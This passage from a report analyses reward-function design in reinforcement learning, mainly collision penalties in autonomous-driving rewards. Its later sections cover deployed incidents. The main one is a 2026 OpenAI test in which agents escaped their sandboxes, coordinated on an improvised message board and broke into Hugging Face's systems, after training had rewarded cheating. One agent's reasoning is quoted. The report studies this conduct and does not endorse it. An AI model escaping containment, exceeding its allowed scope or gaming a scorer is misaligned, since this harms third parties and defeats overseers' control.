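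| The paper leaves out part of the task description | 9 of 10 papers |

The first check concerns *reward shaping*, the practice of adding rewards for habits that usually go with good driving, such as keeping to the middle of the lane. Shaping can speed up learning, but it can also discourage safe driving. One of the 19 papers penalises every lane change, which discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

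### A crash or a parked car

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. They presume that everyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions they could calculate give the crash a higher return.

These rewards rarely leave collisions out. By the present author's count, eight of the nine include a penalty that applies to collisions, and the exception comes from a racing game. The penalties are simply small compared with what the car earns by driving:

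- Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2017), who introduced the CARLA simulator, give 1 for each metre of progress. They subtract 0.00002 for total damage, if the damage scale runs from 0 to 1 as Knox and colleagues describe. Wrecking the car then costs as much as 0.02 millimetres of progress earns.
- Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka (2019) give up to 5 for each tenth of a second of driving and subtract 10 for a collision, so about two tenths of a second make up for it.
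- Wang and colleagues (2020) subtract 50 for a collision but also reward the car for keeping its distance from other vehicles. On an empty road, this earns 225 in the half kilometre before the crash, so a term meant to promote safety outweighs the collision penalty more than four times over.

Under all three rewards, a car still earns the most by arriving safely. In CARLA, for example, a safe one-kilometre drive earns 1,003 and a crash halfway earns 501, because the crash ends the drive.

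### The crash rate a reward accepts

The two rewards that prefer the parked car to the crash may still accept too much risk. To measure this, Knox and colleagues add a third drive, in which the car reaches its destination safely. The test has three steps:

1. Calculate the returns of the safe drive, the crash and the parked car, written $G_{\text{safe}}$, $G_{\text{crash}}$ and $G_{\text{parked}}$.
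2. Imagine a car that arrives safely with probability $s$ and otherwise crashes halfway. Find the value of $s$ at which its average return equals that of the parked car:

$$G_{\text{parked}} = s\,G_{\text{safe}} + (1-s)\,G_{\text{crash}}, \qquad s = \frac{G_{\text{parked}} - G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{safe}} - G_{\text{crash}}}.$$

3. Convert $s$ into a distance. The car makes $s/(1-s)$ safe trips for each crash, and the trip with the crash adds half a trip, so on a route of length $L$ it drives $\left(\frac{s}{1-s} + 0.5\right)L$ per collision.

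A reward by Isele and colleagues (2018), for a car crossing a junction, makes a simple example. The car loses 0.01 for every step of 0.2 seconds, loses 10 for a collision and earns 1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues assume a left turn that is 20 metres long and takes 4 seconds, or 20 steps. A safe turn then returns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and a crash halfway returns −10 − 0.1 = −10.1. A car that stays still until the 20-second time limit loses 0.01 a hundred times, which makes −1. Therefore

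$$s = \frac{-1 + 10.1}{0.8 + 10.1} = 0.835.$$

This is about five safe turns for each crash, or one collision every 0.11 km. Any car that crashes less often than this earns more than one that does not drive.

The most cautious of the nine rewards belongs to LeTS-Drive (Cai and colleagues, 2019), a system for driving through crowds. It subtracts $1000(v^2 + 0.5)$ for a collision at a speed of $v$ metres per second. The same calculation gives about 25 safe trips of 40 metres for each crash, or one collision every 1.02 km. (Knox and colleagues print a crash return of −515.71, which doesn't fit the formula, but their final figure follows from the correct value of about −2,342.)

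For comparison, "Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" estimates how often drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 crash by multiplying the rate of police-reported crashes for this age group by 37, a published estimate of the added risk from alcohol. By this estimate, even LeTS-Drive's reward would favour driving over staying parked for a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as a drunk teenager.

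The comparison implies that a drunk teenager drives about 2,000 km per collision. By this report's calculation, the collision penalty in Isele and colleagues' reward function would have to be about 180,000, instead of 10, to require driving that safe. As with the taxi's threshold of 4/p, the penalty has to cancel the gains from the safe trips, which here are 1.8 points on each of about 100,000 turns.

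### How much depends on the assumptions

The figure of 2,000 is rough. The first version of *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, from April 2021, gave 4,666 with the same 1.02 km for LeTS-Drive, so the estimate for human drivers must have changed. The human figures also leave out crashes that nobody reports to the police. Counting those could raise the human crash rate about 33-fold, based on the two rates that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite, which would reduce the factor of 2,000 to about 60. LeTS-Drive also moves at about 5 km/h among pedestrians, where it has far more chances per kilometre to hit someone than it would on an ordinary road.

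When calculating rewards, Knox and colleagues ignore discounting, assume a route of 1 km where they lack better information, and assume that the car drives well until it crashes. They expect that other assumptions would not change the overall result. This report's recalculations for the junction reward support this. Applying Isele and colleagues' discount factor of 0.99 raises the distance from 0.11 km to about 0.14 km. Counting a car that never sets out as 0 instead of −1 raises it to 0.26 km, and extending the time limit to 60 seconds lowers it to 0.05 km. All of these distances are far below 2,000 km.

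It is less clear whether the test predicts how a trained car will drive. The Gigaflow reward, which produced very safe driving in simulation, would fail the second check. At its most cautious setting, a car that passes five waypoints and then hits something at 10 m/s scores about 5 − 4 = 1, while a parked car scores about 0. Its cars drove safely anyway, because caution slowed them down very little. The test matters more when even the best available driving is dangerous. Human drivers sometimes stay at home in severe weather, but a car that follows one of the nine rewards would set out in conditions no sensible driver would accept.

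### The case for a lenient penalty

A designer might set a low collision penalty on purpose, because under a realistic penalty a car that has just started to learn may stop driving before it has practised enough. This probably happened at a penalty of 5 in the left-turn experiment.

Knox and colleagues accept that a realistic collision penalty can teach a car not to drive, but they object to solving this by changing the objective. The penalty that discourages crashes without stopping the car from driving depends on how well the car currently drives, so it has to rise as the car improves, while what people want from the car stays the same. They therefore propose writing down the true reward first, with a realistic collision penalty, then starting training with a smaller penalty and gradually raising it to the true value. Because the reduction is temporary, the best policy at the end of training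 is the best one under the true reward. A designer could also start from a policy that already drives reasonably well.

Knox and colleagues did not test this schedule, and they leave it to future work to show that such rewards are learnable. Their answer is still a fair criticism of the papers they audited. Eight of the ten papers they studied closely used shaping, and none of the eight said which part of the reward was the true objective and which was there to help learning. Readers therefore can't tell whether a low collision penalty was meant to help training or to reflect how bad a crash is.

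### How experts arrive at these numbers

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) examines how experts design such rewards. The true measure of success is often *sparse*, for example 1 for success and 0 for everything else, and an agent can struggle to learn from it. Experts therefore replace it with a reward that gives feedback at every step, and adjust the new reward by trial and error.

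In a controlled study that imitated this process, Booth and colleagues found signs that experts overfitted their rewards to the set-up in which they tuned them, so the rewards might not suit other set-ups. A driving reward tuned with one learning algorithm and short training runs could therefore fail when someone trains for longer. Booth and colleagues also found that experts typically set rewards by judging how good each action was in each state. A learning algorithm maximises the total, so a reward that looks right step by step can still favour the wrong behaviour. In the reward by Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka, for example, a penalty of 10 looks severe next to a reward of 5 for a good step, but the car takes ten steps per second and could earn 50 in that time.

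Designers can avoid arbitrary weights by expressing everything in money, as Knox and colleagues suggest. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020. If each point in the two-route taxi's reward were worth a dollar, a penalty of that size would mean the taxi accepted at most about a one in 2.9 million risk of killing someone to save four steps. The designer would still have to price injuries and damage, and the taxi would still have to learn from very rare events, but other people could at least check where the penalty for a death came from.

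### Other ways to write a safety term

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) covers a wider range of driving rewards, but it discusses their formulas and does not calculate accepted crash rates. The simplest safety term it describes is a fixed penalty for any collision, and it cites a dozen works that use one. The penalty is the same for a slow bump as for hitting a pedestrian at speed, and it ignores near misses. Some designers scale the penalty with speed, damage or what the car hits. Damage is easy to measure in a simulator but very hard to measure on a road.

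Other rewards penalise danger before a collision. Many use the *time to collision*, which is how long two vehicles would take to hit each other if they kept moving as they are. Abouelazm and colleagues recommend combining a continuous term of this kind with a collision penalty that depends on severity. They found no industry standard that defines safety in a form designers could use in a reward, and call for a framework for validating rewards.

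Progress terms can create dangers too. Some reward speed or distance travelled, so the car can earn reward while driving away from its destination. Others penalise waiting, which is a problem when the car has nowhere to go.

### When the road is blocked

Gu (2024), in *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*, describes a car whose only route is permanently blocked by an obstacle. If the reward function penalises the car for every moment it waits, the total can eventually exceed the penalty for a collision, and the car earns a higher total reward by driving into the obstacle.

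The numbers in this example are this report's own. A taxi is two steps from a fallen tree that blocks the road. Each step subtracts 1 from its reward, and a collision subtracts another 400 and ends the trip, so driving into the tree subtracts 402. If the expected wait is longer than 402 steps, which is less than seven minutes at one step per second, crashing gives a higher reward than waiting. Raising the collision penalty to 4,000 increases this threshold to about 67 minutes. If the tree is never removed and the trip has no time limit, no finite penalty is large enough to make waiting the better choice.

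Discounting removes the problem in this case. At a discount factor of 0.99, the total penalty for waiting forever is only 100, so any collision penalty above 99 keeps the taxi waiting. A time limit also helps, if running out of time has no penalty of its own. Isele and colleagues' junction reward subtracts 0.05 for each second of waiting. Without discounting, the waiting penalty would take about 200 seconds to match the collision penalty of 10, but their episodes end after 20 or 60 seconds.

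Gu proposes checking for such mistakes before training, with the model checker UPPAAL. One query checks whether the car can reach its goal without colliding or leaving the road. On the blocked road it can't, so training the car for that task would be pointless. Another checks that whenever the car is dangerously close to an obstacle, its weighted total of safety, comfort and progress rewards is at most zero, so that progress can't make up for danger. In Gu's single test scenario, a left turn at a junction, the queries about the reward took less than 20 seconds and revealed weights under which progress outweighed the punishment for unsafe situations.

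The query about the weighted total would not catch the blocked-road problem by itself. A crash at −402 and a wait at −500 both pass it, but the taxi chooses the crash because its total is higher. Gu's example reward may have another flaw. It divides the accumulated safety reward by a large number, such as 100, when the car collides. If that reward has fallen to −50, the division raises it to −0.5, so the collision improves the score. Gu notes that the car doesn't need this rule if a shield already prevents collisions.

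### Penalising risk before a collision

*Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) puts the recommendation from the 2024 review into practice. Its reward has a collision penalty that grows with speed, and a separate risk penalty that rises as the car gets too close to another vehicle or an obstacle. Part of the risk penalty uses a fixed clearance, and the other part uses a clearance that depends on how the vehicles are moving. When the learning car is behind another car, for example, this second clearance is the distance needed to prevent a crash if the car in front brakes as hard as possible while the learning car first accelerates and then brakes gently.

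They trained three versions in CARLA and tested them at junctions that had no traffic lights and were not used in training. The first rewards progress and obeying traffic rules, the second adds driving style and comfort, and the third adds the risk penalty. The table gives the share of drives that ended in a collision and then the share that ended off the road.

| Traffic, as a share of the maximum | Progress and rules | With style and comfort | With risk penalty |
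|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42.5%, 23.2% | 35.5%, 0.2% | 19.6%, 7.3% |
| 75% | 55.6%, 17.7% | 53.9%, 0.1% | 30.5%, 8.9% |
| 100% | 61.9%, 16.7% | 62.7%, 0.0% | 38.8%, 12.8% |

Abouelazm and colleagues report that their reward lowers collisions by 21% on average. This matches the drop of 21 percentage points from the second version to the third, which is a relative reduction of about 40%. But more cars left the road, so the total failure rate fell by only about 11.5 points, and in the heaviest traffic about half of all drives still failed. The risk penalty helped, but a car that fails this often is nowhere near fit for use.

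The increase in off-road driving fits Knox and colleagues' warning about shaping. A car can lower its risk penalty by leaving the road to keep away from other vehicles. Abouelazm and colleagues see the increase as a necessary trade-off between keeping a safe distance and completing the task.

They also use the blocked road to motivate their reward, and they blame the problem on safety terms that penalise only the collision. Their remedy may be incomplete, because they still penalise the car for driving below its desired speed, though not for running out of time. By this report's calculation from their published settings, the penalty is 0.125 per step for standing still and 25 for the mildest collision. Without discounting, 200 steps of waiting would add up to the same penalty as that collision, leaving aside the risk penalty for approaching the obstacle.

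### Tools for checking a reward

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) generalises the comparison of drives with a measure of how well a reward agrees with a person's preferences between sets of possible outcomes. For a taxi, the person might compare staying parked with arriving safely on 99 trips out of 100 and crashing on the other. According to the paper, the measure can mislead designers if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person believes. A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), extends the idea from tuning rewards to learning them.

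A reward function could agree with people on most comparisons and still have a serious fault. The seven reward functions that rank a crash above a parked car also rank a safe drive first, as people would. They therefore agree with people on two of the three possible comparisons but get the most important one wrong.

Designers may also fail to anticipate the situation in which their reward goes wrong. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) presents a method that suggests new test environments to the designer. In one case it picked a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the current reward led the car to crash. A simple measure of difficulty had rated such environments as easy. The method recovered good rewards faster than choosing environments at random or by difficulty, but the researchers tested it with a simulated designer whose true reward they had set.

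## What incidents in deployed systems can and cannot show

Knox and colleagues audited rewards from research papers, so their audit doesn't show whether a reward that leaves out safety has ever caused harm outside a laboratory. The closest case in this report is from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers. OpenAI later found that its training had rewarded similar behaviour, but it also names other causes. Two federal investigations of robotaxis have not yet determined a cause.

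### When a reward is to blame

To blame an accident on a reward function, an investigator has to know the function, show that it gives the harmful behaviour more reward than a safer alternative, and rule out other explanations.

Suppose the two-route taxi hits a pedestrian on the fast route. If the owner hands over the reward function, the investigator can see that it has no collision term and that the fast route earns more. But the taxi may have taken the fast route because a dispatcher told it to, or its camera may have missed the pedestrian. The best test would be to train a second taxi that differs only in having a collision term and see whether it still takes the fast route. Researchers can do this in a simulator, but an investigator can rarely do it after a real accident.

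A collision record can't replace this test. Gigaflow had a good record even though its reward was lenient on collisions, so a good record doesn't show that the penalty is heavy enough. Nor does a bad record show that the reward leaves collisions out, since the Avoidance reward counted only collisions and still led to a bad record.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has asked for something similar when AI agents misbehave. According to The Decoder, it wants investigators to ask what "motives" drove the behaviour and how training and deployment conditions produced them.

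### Robotaxis and school buses

Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. Waymo's driverless taxis have had repeated trouble with this rule in Austin, Texas. By early December 2025, the city's school district knew of 20 illegal passings since the school year began, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*. The Robot Report describes a letter from district officials listing 19 of them. Five came after Waymo had assured the district that a software update would solve the problem, and in one case a student was still in the road.

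On 10 December Waymo told the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles to update their software. Waymo cars passed stopped buses in Austin again on 12 and 14 January 2026. The NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, opened its own investigation that month.

*Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (Claims Journal, 2026) quotes a statement by Waymo's chief safety officer that none of the Austin school bus incidents involved a collision. Anyone who judged the cars only by their collisions would have missed all of these incidents.

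A reward that penalises collisions but leaves out the school-bus rule could produce this pattern, because driving past a stopped bus saves time and usually hits nobody. The simulated cars in Tartu treated stop signs in much the same way when their reward left out the signs. But a car would also behave like this if it failed to recognise a stop arm or had a mistake in a hand-written rule. Waymo says it found a software issue that contributed to the incidents, which could mean any of these three causes. To test the reward explanation, an investigator would need to know whether reinforcement learning shaped this part of the car's driving and, if so, what the reward was.

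The failure of the first update doesn't help to choose between these explanations. The update could have failed because it repaired some other part of the software and left a gap in the reward, or because it only partly repaired a recognition fault.

The NTSB is also investigating a collision in Santa Monica, California, in which a Waymo car hit a student pedestrian, who reported minor injuries. The NTSB says a remote assistant in Michigan gave the car directions for moving to the kerb after the collision. Remote assistants can influence what a Waymo car does, so an investigator has to consider their instructions as well as the software.

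Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reported the NTSB's preliminary findings in March. As of early September 2026, the NTSB had not determined the probable cause in either case, so it had not named the training objective as a cause. Both cases involve a single operator, so they provide no evidence about how other companies train their cars.

In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months. Even that report may not explain how the software came to behave as it did, because a finding that it failed to stop for a school bus would be enough to justify a safety recommendation.

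### Agents that left their test environment

More is known about the OpenAI incident, because OpenAI and METR, an outside group, both published detailed accounts in August 2026. OpenAI's is the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. METR's is the *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two METR researchers and a colleague from Redwood Research.

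The incident began with ExploitGym, which tests whether a language model can exploit a given flaw in software. OpenAI ran the test on agents, which are language models that can run commands and use tools over many steps. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate it from the internet and the other agents. The instructions allowed each agent to use only the specified flaw.

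Some agents got out and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of the systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Roughly 95% ran on a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards for the test. This was therefore not an ordinary deployment, although the agents attacked a real company.

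The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One agent concluded, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

OpenAI and METR differ somewhat about what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI describes them as looking for the solutions online, and calls this *reward hacking*, which means earning reward in a way the designer did not intend. METR thinks most of them were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Among 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, about 60% had this as their main aim, while about 30% were looking for solutions or records of other attempts. These percentages are rough, because METR had AI agents classify the attackers and lacked the time to check the results carefully. METR's agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

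METR's explanation fits another of its findings. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents worked out how to generate the correct answers without solving the tasks. They did not simply submit them, because they had read the paper describing the test and expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by a forbidden route. OpenAI had not included such a check, so the agents could have received full marks straight away.

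The break-in therefore gained the agents nothing in the actual scoring that they couldn't have had without it, which complicates the second condition for blaming a reward. ExploitGym was also an evaluation, so its scores measured the model but did not train it. If a reward caused this behaviour, it must have come from the model's earlier training.

### What training had rewarded

OpenAI reviewed its training runs and found that similar behaviour had earned rewards. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original, copied it and received a positive reward. In another, an agent had to set a particular time for a post on a test website, but the website offered no way to do this. The agent took control of its environment, changed the time and also received a reward.

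According to OpenAI, cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the incident, and in at least one run the agent also probed the surrounding systems more often. In these examples, OpenAI knew what the reward was, and the out-of-scope behaviour increased it. The examples fit the first of the four failures, a missing safety term, because the reward depended on the result and included no penalty for how the agent achieved it.

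A model becomes more capable during training, so it may cheat more often partly because it gets better at finding ways to cheat. A second training run with the same tasks and a penalty for leaving the permitted scope would be much stronger evidence than a rising rate of cheating within one run.

OpenAI itself names several other causes:

- *Impossible tasks.* No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. By the author's own arithmetic, an unsolved task came up there about 47 times as often as a solved one.
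- *Persistence.* The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to look for a way out of the sandbox.
- *Other agents.* OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an approved tool. It believes that they generalised this habit to unapproved channels.

It is hard to explain the cooperation as the result of rewarding each agent for its own success. METR describes agents that risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others, and some were still willing to do so when they had plenty of time left. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but it implies that the incident resulted partly from how training for one situation carried over to another.

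Standing instructions also affected the model's behaviour. In tests after the incident, OpenAI found that its normal ChatGPT set-up could reduce the tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. A model's behaviour can therefore change greatly without any change to the reward used to train it.

Faulty isolation explains how the agents reached Hugging Face, but not why they tried. It may also have affected what they learned. OpenAI says it trained the prototype while agents already had an unintended message board and a route to the internet. A weak sandbox gives an agent more chances to break the rules successfully, and a reward that leaves out the rules then reinforces the successful attempts. This makes it difficult to separate the effects of the faulty isolation from those of the reward.

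Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that people also missed chances to stop the agents. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken over an internal service. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed its cybersecurity tests two days later.

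The evidence points to a combination of causes. Rewarding task success without regard to scope probably made the agents more willing to break the rules, impossible tasks gave them a reason to do so, and faulty isolation let them reach another company. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI reached a similar conclusion, that the incident was as much a failure of alignment (whether models act as their developers intend) as of security.

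The only evidence for the claim about training is OpenAI's own account. METR's agreement with the company excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training, and METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, although METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. OpenAI had little to gain from admitting it had rewarded this kind of behaviour, which makes the admission more credible, but outsiders can't check how much the reward contributed.

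### What OpenAI has changed

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". It says this documentation would ideally be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and says it is still working on a framework.

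The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that, under the accompanying guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding reward hacks and should penalise models that try to exploit their test environments. Developers should also use stronger sandboxes and live monitoring that can pause a run automatically. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the later use of a model.

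A person or another model must recognise an exploit before it can be penalised. OpenAI notes that users often want an intelligent agent to find shortcuts, so it is hard to separate exploits from useful shortcuts during training. The Tartu researchers had the same difficulty in trying to define when a car had given way. A separate score for harm, as in Safe RLHF, would not remove this difficulty.

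By November, OpenAI had reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It also wrote that developers should not rely on sandboxes alone and should train frontier models without live internet access. Changing the rewards and the isolation together is sensible if both contributed to the incident. But if such incidents now stop, that alone will not show which change was responsible.

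### Why real incidents are hard to attribute

Simulators and standard benchmarks leave out much of what mattered in these cases, such as a robotaxi's remote assistant or staff who see a warning and let the test continue. Real incidents include these factors, so they are the most realistic evidence of how a gap in a reward leads to harm. Incidents can also reveal hazards that nobody thought to simulate, such as hundreds of supposedly isolated agents working together.

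But each of these details is also a possible cause, and investigators can't remove them one at a time. They also depend on the company for access to the reward function, the training records and the system itself. After the July incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype behind most of the attack, and METR could not run it.
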